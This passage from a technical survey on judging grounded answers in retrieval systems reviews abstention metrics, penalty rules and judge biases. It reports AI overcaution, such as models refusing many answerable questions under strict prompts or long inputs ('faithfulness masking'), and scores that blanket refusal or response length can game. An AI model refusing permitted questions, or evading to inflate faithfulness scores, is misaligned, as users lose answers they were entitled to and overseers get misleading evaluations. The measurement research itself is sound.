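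### Deciding whether the source allows an answer

To decide whether an abstention was right, a judge doesn't need to see the answer at all. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, classify each pair of a question *Q* and a source *C*. The source is *sufficient* if and only if

there exists an answer A′ that is plausible for Q given the information in C.

A′ is "plausible" if it is the kind of answer the question calls for, such as a place when the question asks where someone was born. It doesn't have to be true, so an outdated return policy can still be sufficient.

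The definition allows a judge to combine facts but not to invent a link between them. If the source says only that Bob's mother was born in New York, it doesn't settle where Bob was born. It would settle this if it also said that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. The standard for ambiguity is strict. "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't settle which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the source adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, it is sufficient. Many readers would assume France even without the train, so a judge that applies this standard will accept some abstentions that those readers would find unhelpful.

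Joren and colleagues class a source as insufficient if its information is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory, and they have no label for a partly sufficient source. This works well when a search returns both a shop's old return policy and its new one, since the two may not show which is current. The problem comes with questions that have several parts, because a source that answers only some of them is classed as insufficient as a whole. Mohammadi avoids this by scoring each part separately.

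Joren and colleagues tested several methods on 115 hand-labelled pairs. They deliberately made the test hard by including sources that discuss the right person or subject but don't answer the question.

| Method | Needs a reference answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, with one worked example | No | 93.0% |
| FLAMe, a smaller judge | No | 87.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, instructions only | No | 87.0% |
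| NLI model that checks whether the source entails the reference answer | Yes | 82.6% |
| Text search for the reference answer | Yes | 80.9% |

The published rates imply that Gemini with an example made eight errors, judging four insufficient sources sufficient and four sufficient sources insufficient. With so few pairs, its true accuracy could be from about 87 to 96 per cent. The NLI model missed 27 per cent of the sufficient sources, partly because a source can support a plausible answer other than the reference. FLAMe has a short input limit, so it processed the source in chunks of 1,600 tokens and classed the whole source as sufficient if any chunk was. This method can miss an answer spread over two chunks.

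Using Gemini's labels, Joren and colleagues found that 55.4 per cent of the questions they sampled from MuSiQue lacked a sufficient source. The questions in this dataset require combining up to four facts, and the sample came from those its makers labelled answerable. Perhaps many of the makers' labels are wrong, or perhaps Gemini fails to follow longer chains of facts. The 115 pairs used to test Gemini came from other datasets, so its 93 per cent accuracy on them doesn't show which explanation is right.

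The label "answerable" can also be based on a different source from the one the system was given. In the MARO study, it means that the full collection of 245 reports contains the answer, but the simple RAG system received only eight retrieved passages per question. It refused 18 answerable questions in the first run. The retrieved passages contained all the annotated evidence for one of these questions, some of it for seven and none for ten. Those ten refusals may have accurately reflected what the search found, unless retrieved passages that weren't annotated as evidence also contained the answer.

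A judge that also explains why the source doesn't allow an answer would be more useful to a developer. Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, distinguish six reasons:

| Reason | Example |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity | The question mentions "the company", and the source describes two |
| Contradiction | The source gives revenue as both $10 million and $12 million |
| Missing information | The source doesn't name the chief executive |
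| False premise | The question is about a division that doesn't exist |
| Wrong level of detail | The question asks for a city's average income, and the source gives two people's salaries |
| Request for an opinion | The question asks which painting is more beautiful, and the source gives only their sizes |

Muhamed and colleagues had language models introduce problems into answerable questions and sources at three levels of severity. At the mildest level, a careful reader can still answer. More than 30 models then had to answer each question or choose a reason for refusing. When there were several documents, even the strongest models tested gave the right reason less than half the time, and some models refused more than 60 per cent of the answerable questions. The researchers also found that noticing a problem and naming it are separate skills. They tested models that answer questions, not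 judges, but a judge has to detect the same problems.

### Making both decisions at once

Suppose a judge recognises abstentions with accuracy *p* and decides answerability with accuracy *q*. If its errors are independent, its verdict on whether the answer was right to abstain or to respond is correct with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

The term (1 − p)(1 − q) covers cases where two errors cancel out. Using the 88 per cent from AbstentionBench and the 93 per cent from *Sufficient Context* gives about 83 per cent. The two figures come from different models and data, so this is only a rough guide.

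*GroUSE* (Muller, Loison and colleagues, 2024) tests both decisions with 144 short cases, made from nine questions in 16 versions each, with small changes to the source and the answer. Some answers abstain honestly, some abstain even though the source answers the question, and some add related information after abstaining. Unlike the MARO study, GroUSE counts an honest abstention as correct when it adds useful related information.

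The judge rates each answer's relevance and completeness, but it must leave relevance blank if the answer abstains and completeness blank if the source contains no answer. The blanks therefore show whether the judge thinks the answer abstained and whether it thinks the source contains an answer. GPT-4 got the abstention scores right in 98.6 per cent of cases, human annotators in about 97 per cent, and GPT-4o in 83.3 per cent.

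These numbers look better than they are because most of the cases don't require the judge to question the answer. Only three of the 16 versions contain an unnecessary abstention or a failure to abstain. A judge that accepted every abstention as correct, and assumed that every other answer had a basis in the source, would pass the other 13 versions, or 81.3 per cent. GPT-4o passed 120 cases, only three more than the 117 that such a judge would pass. The judges also saw a reference answer, which could show them whether the question was answerable.

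*Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) presents a harder benchmark, ContextualJudgeBench, in which a judge has to pick the better response in each of 2,000 pairs. In 500 of the pairs, one response refuses and the other answers. In half of these, the source settles the question, and a language model wrote a convincing refusal that claims specific information is missing. In the other half, the source doesn't settle the question, and a model told not to say "I don't know" invented an answer.

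Each judge saw every pair twice, with the order of the responses swapped, and had to choose correctly both times. Random guessing would succeed on 25 per cent of pairs.

| Judge | Picked the answer when the source settled the question | Picked the refusal when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 96.0% | 48.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.0% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4o | 64.0% | 52.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.6% | 48.0% |
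| Skywork-70B | 82.4% | 11.2% |
| Ragas | 62.4% | 60.0% |
| MiniCheck-7B | 93.6% | 20.4% |

Under the instructions, a faithful response should refuse if the source lacks the information, but o1 consistently chose the refusal in fewer than half of the cases where refusing was correct. Xu and colleagues suggest that judges favour responses with concrete content, and that training models as judges may make this worse. In line with this explanation, Skywork-70B, a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained to compare responses, chose correct refusals far less often than the original model.

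MiniCheck has a different problem, because it checks for literal support, which an honest abstention lacks. It scores each response separately, so their order makes no difference, and guessing would succeed half the time. It rated the honest abstention above the invented answer in only 20.4 per cent of pairs.

The two halves of the test come from different datasets, and the sources that settle the question are on average more than three times as long as those that don't. Part of the gap between o1's 96.0 and 48.4 per cent may be due to these differences. The instructions also asked judges to consider faithfulness, completeness and conciseness in order. When Xu and colleagues gave them only the criterion relevant to each pair, correct refusals were among the cases where judges improved most, so a developer may do better to ask about abstention in a separate prompt.

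These judges date from 2025 or earlier, but a newer study found similar weaknesses in small open models. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, tested 14 models with up to 27 billion parameters on ContextualJudgeBench. They counted whichever of the two responses a model assigned the higher probability as its choice, rather than asking it for a verdict. Across the whole benchmark, the models scored only slightly above the 50 per cent expected by chance.

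This method has a length bias. The usual score for a response of *T* tokens is the sum of the logarithms of their probabilities,

s = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T.

Every term is negative or zero, so longer responses tend to score lower. If each token contributes −0.5, a 10-token refusal scores −5 and a 60-token answer scores −30, regardless of what is in the source. Franzone and colleagues therefore divided the sum by *T* on their own legal benchmark, which would give both responses −0.5.

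That benchmark controls whether each question is answerable through its choice of source passages, so a judge doesn't have to decide. It uses 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, each with a known supporting passage. In the answerable versions, the source consists of that passage and nine others. In the unanswerable versions, it consists of ten other passages, none from the same topic section as the supporting one. A judge, GPT-OSS-120B, then classifies each answer as an attempt, an abstention or unusable, and checks the quality of any attempt. Preferences rebuilt from other models' labels agreed with this judge's in 91.7 per cent of pairs and reversed them in 1.2 per cent, though models can share the same mistakes.

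Training judges on pairs of better and worse responses helped. On ContextualJudgeBench, Ministral 8B improved most on the refusal pairs. On the legal benchmark, the best mix of legal and general examples raised accuracy by up to 25.6 points. Muller and colleagues saw a similar effect in 2024 when they trained Llama 3 8B on about 1,000 of GPT-4's evaluations. Its pass rates on the two abstention scores rose from 52.8 and 46.5 per cent to 91.7 per cent on both.

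## How can a score accept honest abstention without rewarding evasion?

Counting abstentions as unsupported discourages honest ones, but counting them all as faithful gives full marks to a system that refuses every question. A useful score has to give credit for an honest "The policy does not say whether sale items are covered" without rewarding a system that gives that reply to every question.

### Faithfulness masking

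*Not All Needles Are Found* uses the term *faithfulness masking* for a high faithfulness score that hides excessive refusal. The study hid facts in long stretches of Balzac's novels and gave four models 30-question quizzes. Some questions asked for a stated fact, some required an inference, and others asked about things the text didn't contain. On the last kind, a model scored for faithfulness if it didn't invent an answer. The study tested each model with a standard prompt and a strict one, which added "Don't make it up" and told the model to reply that the text doesn't mention the matter. The table shows results for two models at their maximum input length.

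| Model and prompt | Stated facts found | Inferences right | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, standard | 89% | 88% | 73% |
| GPT-5 mini, strict | 72% | 68% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, standard | 99% | 92% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, strict | 97% | 94% | 87% |

The strict prompt raised faithfulness for both models, but GPT-5 mini also stopped answering many questions that the text answered. With the strict prompt and the facts clustered around the middle of the text, it scored 0 per cent on both stated facts and inferences, and 100 per cent on faithfulness. That result comes from a single quiz. The grader marked answers only as right or wrong, so the zeros could include wrong answers as well as refusals, but the perfect faithfulness score makes blanket refusal more likely. The model got the same three scores with the standard prompt in another clustered arrangement, so strict instructions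 aren't the only cause.

Long inputs can also make other models refuse. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) found that Claude Haiku refused no questions with a false premise when the input was 2,000 tokens long, but refused 89.6 per cent of them at 128,000. According to the study, a test that asks only about absent facts can't distinguish a model that checked the text from one that refuses without checking.

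### Reporting two numbers

The simplest remedy is to report groundedness beside the share of answerable questions that the system answered. A system that refuses everything would score 100 per cent on groundedness and 0 per cent on the share answered.

This works best if the answerable and unanswerable questions are the same questions. Otherwise a system can do well by recognising the type of question without checking the source. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, therefore built PFaithBench from pairs. Each question comes once with a text that contains the key information and once with an edited text that lacks it. They report two error rates:

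over-answering = P(the model answers, given the text without the evidence),
over-abstention = P(the model abstains, given the text with the evidence).

A model passes a pair if it answers with the evidence and abstains without it. Here are five of the 39 models they tested.

| Model | Over-answering | Over-abstention | Pairs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.2% | 48.4% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, thinking | 17.3% | 8.6% | 74.7% |
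| Gemma 4 31B | 23.0% | 7.5% | 69.9% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, thinking | 56.6% | 2.1% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, thinking | 84.7% | 1.0% | 15.0% |

Olmo 3 7B had the lowest over-answering rate of the 39 models, so a score that counted only unsupported answers would rank it first. But it abstained on almost half of the questions that the source text settled. Qwen3.6 27B passed the same share of pairs but had the opposite fault of giving unsupported answers, which was the more common fault among the 39 models.

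Neither extreme strategy earns anything on pairs. If a system answers with probability *q* regardless of the text, it passes a pair with probability

q(1 − q),

which is 0 for a system that always answers or always refuses, and never more than 25 per cent. Balanced accuracy would give all these systems 50 per cent.

A model can pass a pair even if its answer is wrong. When the answer also had to be correct, the score of the best model, Qwen3.5 9B, fell from 74.7 to 64.4 per cent. Someone also has to find and remove the key information, so the method suits a prepared test better than live traffic.

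### TRUST-SCORE

Song, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, combine answering and refusing in a single number. Their TRUST-SCORE is for models that answer from retrieved documents and cite them:

TRUST-SCORE = (F1_RG + EM_F1 + F1_CG) / 3.

The three parts measure refusals, claims and citations. The first, *grounded refusals*, is

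F1_RG = (F1_ref + F1_ans) / 2.

For F1_ref, precision is the share of the model's refusals that were on unanswerable questions, and recall is the share of unanswerable questions that it refused. F1_ans is the same calculation for answers and answerable questions. A question counts as answerable if the documents support at least one claim in the reference answer, so a model loses points for refusing a question that the documents answer only in part.

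A system that ignores the documents in Song and colleagues' test sets can still score for grounded refusals. With *A* answerable and *U* unanswerable questions, it gets U/(2U + A) if it always refuses and A/(2A + U) if it always answers.

| Test set | Answerable / unanswerable | Always refuses | Always answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 610 / 338 | 26.3% | 39.2% |
| QAMPARI | 295 / 705 | 41.3% | 22.8% |
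| ELI5 | 207 / 793 | 44.2% | 17.1% |

On ELI5, where most questions are unanswerable, a system that refuses everything scores far better on grounded refusals than one that answers everything, so that measure alone would be a poor guide. The other two parts of TRUST-SCORE correct for this. A system that only refuses makes no claims and cites nothing, so if empty answers count as 0 on those two parts, its overall score on ELI5 is 14.7 per cent.

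The claims part also removes a reward for going beyond the source. Suppose a reference answer contains four claims and the documents support two of them. Under the measure that Song and colleagues replaced, a faithful model could get at most 2/4, while a model that supplied the rest from memory could get 4/4. Song and colleagues count only the two supported claims, so both models can get 2/2. They average this recall once over the questions the model answered and once over the answerable questions, then combine the averages. Answering an unanswerable question lowers the first average, and refusing an answerable one lowers the second.

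A version of Llama 2 7B fine-tuned by Song and colleagues often made both errors. Among about 41,000 faulty responses, it answered 13,067 questions that it should have refused and refused 8,786 that it should have answered. They then trained models on pairs of good and bad responses. These models scored higher on correct refusals than competing methods did, by 16.9 points on ASQA, 22.2 on QAMPARI and 4.1 on ELI5.

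### A separate check for evasive answers

A developer can also leave abstentions out of the groundedness score and check them separately, as with Granite Guardian's "evasiveness" criterion. In their legal study, Franzone and colleagues give faithfulness labels only to attempted answers, so refusals don't affect the faithfulness results. They count a response as an attempt if it calls the passages insufficient but still gives a substantive answer, so adding a disclaimer doesn't exempt an unsupported claim from being labeled.

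When four models judged the same 2,400 responses, pairs of judges agreed 99.9 per cent of the time on whether a response attempted an answer, and 84.3 per cent of the time on whether the attempts were faithful. But most abstentions in the study were the same stock sentence, which made them unusually easy to recognise. On the longer replies in the MARO study, a judge's verdict on refusals matched the reviewers' only 56 per cent of the time.

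An answer can also be evasive without refusing. Suppose a customer asks whether the shop refunds shipping fees and the chatbot replies, "The shop has rules about returns and shipping fees." The policy supports this reply, and it looks like an attempt to answer, but it doesn't tell the customer whether shipping fees are refunded. Franzone and colleagues also check for completeness, and fail an answer that omits the key point or an essential condition. This check needs a reference answer, which a live system lacks, so a live system would have to rely on something like Amazon Bedrock's relevance score.

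### A preference order for legal answers

Franzone and colleagues used these labels to train and test *reward models*, which score responses and often guide the training of other models. For each question, they compared responses in pairs. If the passages contain the supporting evidence, four rules apply in order, and the first difference decides:

1. An attempt beats an abstention.
2. A fully supported answer beats one that isn't.
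3. A correct answer beats an incorrect one.
4. A complete answer beats an incomplete one.

If the passages lack the evidence needed to answer, an abstention ranks above an attempted answer, regardless of any other quality. Of the 1,220 pairs with a clear preference, 957 depended on whether the response should have answered at all.

This order discourages evasion, but when the passages settle a question, it ranks even an answer that contradicts them above an abstention, because the first rule applies before the second. A reward model that follows this order would score a wrong filing deadline above "I could not find the deadline". In law or medicine, ranking contradicted answers below unnecessary abstentions would be safer.

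The models that wrote the responses made both kinds of error. Given only the supporting passage, which answered the question, they attempted an answer just 81.2 per cent of the time. Without it, they correctly abstained 95.0 per cent of the time when the other passages were random, but only 73.8 per cent when a semantic search had chosen passages similar to the question. A test that used only random passages would therefore overestimate how reliably these models abstain.

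The reward models improved with training, but the results depended heavily on response length. In pairs where abstaining was right, the abstention averaged 12 tokens and the attempted answer averaged 104, so a model could learn to judge by length. Franzone and colleagues rewrote responses to reduce the difference in length. The table shows how often Ministral 8B preferred the better legal response after different kinds of training.

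| Training pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.3% |
| Legal | 61.9% |
| General | 67.6% |
| Legal, with balanced lengths | 81.8% |
| General, and legal with balanced lengths | 84.9% |

The researchers had rewritten the test pairs in the same way, so some of the gain may come from recognising the rewritten responses. The results on ContextualJudgeBench are better evidence, because its test pairs kept their original wording. After the combined training, Ministral 8B preferred a correct refusal over an invented answer in 78 per cent of pairs, up from 30. It also preferred an answer over an unnecessary refusal in 93 per cent, up from 74. A model that had only learned to favour refusals would have done worse on the second measure. Each figure comes from only about 50 pairs, and the researchers didn't test whether these reward models help other models write better answers.

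### A penalty for wrong answers

The remedies so far measure abstention after a model has responded. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) propose a rule that also specifies when a model should abstain. They argue that ordinary tests reward guessing, because a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, while a guess might score 1. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining.

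Under their rule, the instructions state a confidence threshold *t*. A correct answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t). If the model's answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

This is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*, so answering pays only above that level of confidence. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 and 9 points for 0.9. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for 0.75, but its formula gives 3.)

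An invented test has 100 questions. The source settles 70 of them and leaves 30 unanswerable. One system always answers, getting 65 questions right and 35 wrong, including all 30 unanswerable ones. A more careful system gets 57 right and 5 wrong, and abstains on all 30 unanswerable questions and 8 answerable ones. A third system abstains on every question.

| System | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Plain accuracy | Score at t = 0.75 |
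|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 65 | 35 | 0 | 65% | 65 − 3 × 35 = −40 |
| Careful | 57 | 5 | 38 | 57% | 57 − 3 × 5 = 42 |
| Always refuses | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | 0 |

Plain accuracy ranks the system that always answers above the careful system, even though the first invents an answer to every question that the source leaves open. The penalty rule reverses this ranking and gives no points for refusing every question.

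The careful system beats the one that always answers only when *t* is above about 0.21. But setting *t* too high rewards evasion again, because a system scores above 0 only if the share of its answers that are right exceeds *t*. The careful system gets 57 of its 62 answers right, or 92 per cent, so at a threshold of 0.95 it would score −38, and a system that refused everything would rank first with 0.

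Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses a score that matches the rule at *t* = 0.5 in its AA-Omniscience benchmark (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). The benchmark has 6,000 factual questions and a scale from −100 to 100. A model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0. The three systems above would score 30, 52 and 0 on this scale.

### Applying the rule to a source

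Kalai and colleagues designed the rule mainly for factual questions, but they note that retrieval doesn't remove the need for it. If the search finds nothing useful, a test that gives no credit for abstaining still rewards guessing.

When a model has to answer from a source, "right" has to mean that the source supports the answer, whether or not the answer is true. If the chatbot's invented refund time happened to be true, it would earn 1 point on a factual test but should lose 3 on a test of groundedness. The probability *p* is then the chance that the source supports the answer, so a model should abstain when *p* is too low, even if it is certain of the fact from memory.

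The original rule gives 0 to both honest and unnecessary abstentions. If the test's makers know which questions are answerable, they could instead give 1 point for an honest abstention and −1 for an unnecessary one. The careful system would then score 42 + 30 − 8 = 64, and the system that always abstains would score 30 − 70 = −40. Without the deduction, always abstaining would earn 30 points.

These extra points also change when answering is the better choice. Suppose the chance that the source settles the question is *p*, and the model is sure that its answer is right if the source does settle it. Answering has an expected score of p − 3(1 − p) and abstaining has (1 − p) − p, so answering is better whenever *p* is above 2/3, although the threshold in the instructions is still 0.75. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 3 to 5 would restore that threshold.

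Answers with several claims are also difficult to score. Kalai and colleagues suggest treating a response as an error if it contains any falsehood, but add that counting the errors would be natural too. If each supported claim earned a point, a system could raise its score by adding trivial sentences from the source. Scoring each part of the user's question once, as Mohammadi does, avoids this.

The judge's own errors limit how strict the rule can be. If a judge has a keep rate of *k*, a supported answer has an expected score of

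k − (1 − k) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if *k* is greater than *t*. The two commercial decision models that Hobbs and Hinson tested on LLM-AggreFact kept about 89 per cent of supported claims on average. With such a judge and a threshold of 0.9, even a system whose answers were all supported would lose points on average by answering. At 0.75 the rule still works, but the judge's errors blur the differences. With a keep rate of 89 per cent and a catch rate of 66 per cent, the careful system's expected score falls from 42 to about 24, and that of the system that always answers rises from −40 to −21.

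### Objections to the penalty rule

One objection is that models abstain much more when given the explicit option, but barely respond to changes in the stated threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models on factual questions without a source. At *t* = 0.75, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20 to 91 per cent. With that line in place, raising *t* from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but it lowered it by 0.8 percentage points.

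They also did poorly when Moon told them the probability that an answer was right and asked whether to give it. They averaged 0.037 on a measure where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it. A high abstention rate is therefore not evidence that a model has compared its confidence with the threshold.

This is a problem for the rule as an instruction, but less so as a score. If a model ignores the threshold, its wrong answers will still lower its score. A developer can also apply the threshold outside the model, by estimating the probability that each answer is right and withholding answers that fall below *t*. Moon found that this beat the "I abstain" line at *t* = 0.5 when the estimates had been calibrated on the same kind of questions, but did worse than that line at *t* = 0.75 when they had been calibrated on a different dataset. Training may also help. *Reinforcement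 Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports training a single model to change its behaviour according to the target in the prompt.

Another objection is that a system that refuses everything can still outrank useful ones. The rule also appears in the *Nature* version of the OpenAI paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. According to Moon, four frontier models in its case study abstained more as *t* rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they all scored below a system that always abstains. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, the ranking at 0.75 is reasonable, because the models' answers did more harm than good overall. If a wrong answer does less harm than that, the threshold is too high for the task.

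No single threshold suits every use, because a wrong opening time matters less than a wrong dose. Kalai and colleagues accept that the penalty would ideally reflect real harm, but consider this impractical for a general benchmark because harm varies with the problem and the user. They argue that even a somewhat arbitrary threshold allows objective grading if the instructions state it. A developer testing one product knows more about the consequences and can set different thresholds for opening times and doses. Publishing the numbers of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions would let readers recalculate the score with their own threshold.

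## What makes judges err, and how much does the choice of judge matter?

Two judges with the same balanced accuracy can reject largely different claims. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and three MiniCheck models as checkers on the development set of LLM-AggreFact. They split RAGTruth, one of the benchmark's datasets, into its four parts, which made 14 datasets in total.

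GPT-4 Turbo and the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck model did best, with average balanced accuracies of 76.9 and 76.7 per cent. Godbole and Jia measured the overlap between the two models' rejections by dividing the number of claims both rejected by the number at least one rejected. If each model rejects 100 claims and 60 are the same, the overlap is 60/140, or 43 per cent. The overlap was below 50 per cent on 5 of the 14 datasets and below 65 per cent on 9. A developer who reads the rejected claims to learn what a system gets wrong could therefore reach different conclusions depending on the checker.

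Some of this disagreement is probably noise on borderline claims, but judges also have weaknesses that push their errors in one direction.

### Long sources

Some checkers can read only a short text at a time. They cut the source into chunks, judge the claim against each chunk and keep the most favorable verdict. A claim that combines two distant passages can then fail against every chunk.

Godbole and Jia measured the effect of splitting documents into chunks by running the same 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck model twice, once on whole documents and once on chunks of 500 tokens. On WiCE, chunking raised the share of supported claims that the model wrongly rejected from 15.7 to 35.7 per cent and lowered the share of unsupported claims that it accepted from 13.7 to 9.8 per cent.

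Judges also become less accurate as the source gets longer, even when they can read all of it. *LongNovel* (2026) tested whether models could detect hallucinations in summaries of novels. The accuracy of Qwen3-14B fell from 0.588 with 16,000 tokens of text to 0.517 with 100,000, barely better than chance. Some models repeated themselves or wrote a new summary instead of checking the one they had. The accuracy of commercial models fell too. Searching for relevant passages first didn't reliably help. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy with that method was only 0.530 at 64,000 tokens.

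Common benchmarks hardly test judges on long documents. According to *Fast and Faithful* (2026), the longest document in RAGTruth has 2,632 tokens, so a good score on it is little evidence of how a judge would handle a long contract or a hospital record.

### Paraphrase and copied wording

Supported claims often share words with the source, so a checker can do fairly well by relying on shared wording. Godbole and Jia measured shared wording as the percentage of a claim's two-word sequences that also occur in the source.

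| Claim | Shared two-word sequences | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Items may be returned within 90 days. | 4 of 6 | Unsupported |
| Customers have thirty days to send goods back. | 0 of 7 | Supported |

A checker that relied on shared wording would get both claims wrong, and all five checkers tended to make these errors. In summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims that shared the most wording with the source. They also rejected supported claims more often when the claims shared little wording with the source.

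Shared wording may not explain the whole pattern, because heavily paraphrased claims may also be harder to judge for other reasons, such as the inference they require. Either way, a system that copies sentences from its source will look better than an equally faithful system that rewrites them.

### Numbers and dates

A wrong number usually changes only one word of a sentence, as "90 days" does above. Checking a number can also require a calculation or a judgement about rounding. *NumPert* (2025) altered the numbers in claims and evidence in six ways, for example by replacing them at random or turning them into ranges. All the fact-checking models it tested were highly vulnerable to these changes, especially when a number was hidden or made negative.

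It is hard to find measurements from 2025 or 2026 that show how often judges catch wrong dates, separately from other errors. A developer whose system often gives deadlines in its answers can test this by changing the dates in some supported answers and counting how many the judge flags.

### The judge's own knowledge

A judge should go by the source even when it conflicts with what the judge learned in training. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges on a simpler version of this task. Each judge saw a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and had to decide whether the candidate matched the reference. The researchers then replaced the reference with a wrong answer. For a question about a famous goalkeeper, for instance, they replaced Gianluigi Buffon with Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer. A judge that followed the instructions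 would accept "Joyce John II" and reject "Gianluigi Buffon".

The table shows accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, when the new reference was a random answer of the same type.

| Judge | Original reference | Swapped reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3 30B, thinking | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

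Half of the candidates matched the reference, so a judge that rejected every candidate would score 50 per cent. Most of the errors were in fact rejections of candidates that matched the swapped reference. But Llama's 36.2 per cent is too low for that to be the only problem. Accuracy here is

(share of matching answers accepted + share of non-matching answers rejected) / 2.

Llama accepted at least 27.6 per cent of the answers that were true but contradicted the reference, because it could have rejected at most 72.4 per cent of them, even if it had also rejected every matching answer.

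When the swapped reference matched the judge's own knowledge, accuracy hardly fell, which is good evidence that this knowledge caused the errors. Lee and colleagues call the problem a fundamental limitation, and neither detailed instructions nor a request to reason step by step solved it. *Task Matters* (2025) also found that GPT-4o relied on its own knowledge as a judge, and suggests that stronger models may be even more affected. GPT-5's small drop and Qwen3 30B's much better result when it could think first suggest otherwise.

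The references in this test were single phrases, and randomly swapped ones are often absurd. With plausible wrong answers instead, GPT-4o fell only to 77.1 per cent on SciQ. It is hard to find a similar test with whole documents that counts how often judges accept true claims the document doesn't mention. That would be the most useful measurement for RAG, where such claims are common.

### Preference for its own model family

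Judges may give higher scores to text that resembles their own. One explanation, which *Who Judges Matters* (2026) takes from earlier research, is that a model scores predictable text higher, and its own writing is more predictable to it than other text.

Measuring this is difficult because a model that scores its own answers highly may simply have written better answers. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, therefore used human scores as a control. Leaving out some constants, their model is

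judge's score = β × human score + γ × (own answer) + λ × (same family).

Each bracket is 1 if the description applies and 0 if it doesn't, and the family term excludes the judge's own answers. Suppose β is 0.8, γ is 0.25, and people score two answers at 0.5 each. The judge then gives 0.40 to the answer from another company's model and 0.65 to its own.

Nine models answered 596 prompts and scored all the answers on six qualities, including faithfulness. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers and those of their model families. Two older Claude models showed almost no preference, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. The human scores used to control for quality were noisy, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28, so some of the apparent favouritism could be real differences in quality.

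Newer results also differ on whether judges favor their own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had models rank answers to medical questions. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. But *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found that models in three families had no significant preference for their own answers after subtracting human scores and the average effect of the other judges.

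There is only weak evidence that models strongly favour their own answers when judging groundedness. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, had three models judge whether long answers stayed within a supplied document. The models scored their own answers 3.23 per cent higher on average than those of other models, but this comparison doesn't control for the quality of the answers. Here are the scores each judge gave two of the systems on the public and private halves of the test.

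| Judge | Public half: Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Private half: Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90.2, 88.4 | 89.8, 88.4 |
| GPT-4o | 76.0, 72.7 | 73.2, 73.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.6, 87.7 | 83.5, 82.2 |

Claude was the only judge that put Claude ahead on the public half, which looks like self-preference, but it put Gemini ahead on the private half. Differences in strictness between judges are much larger and more stable. GPT-4o scored Gemini's answers 14 to 17 points lower than Gemini itself did.

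In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked itself second for faithfulness, while two other companies' models ranked it first. Selvam and Ghosh also found no general leniency towards a model's own answers when they tested judges with planted contradictions. Using a judge from another model family is still a sensible precaution in a comparison, since it usually costs nothing extra.

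### The wording of the prompt

Jacovi and colleagues also tried seven prompt templates on about 400 human-labelled answers. Depending on the template, GPT-4o accepted between 18 and 98 per cent of the ungrounded answers. The strictest template, which made the judge double-check its verdicts, also rejected 39 per cent of the grounded ones.

No prompt template was best for every judge. Switching from a template called "implicit span-level" to one that asked for a label and a reason for each sentence in a structured format raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's macro F1 from 56.7 to 71.5 per cent but lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 70.2 to 56.0. A team that replaces its judge therefore has to test its prompt again.

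Even a slight change can matter with a newer model. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a later version of the benchmark, tested GPT-5 with the old prompt and a slightly modified one on 320 labelled answers. The published rates imply these counts:

| Prompt | Grounded answers kept (of 252) | Ungrounded answers caught (of 68) | Same verdict as the human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 234 | 19 | 79.1% |
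| Modified | 183 | 46 | 71.6% |

The modified prompt more than doubled the number of ungrounded answers caught, but it also produced 51 more false alarms. In a smaller test of which answer judges prefer, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that rewording the prompt without changing its meaning reversed the preference in 5 of 20 cases.

### Correcting for chance

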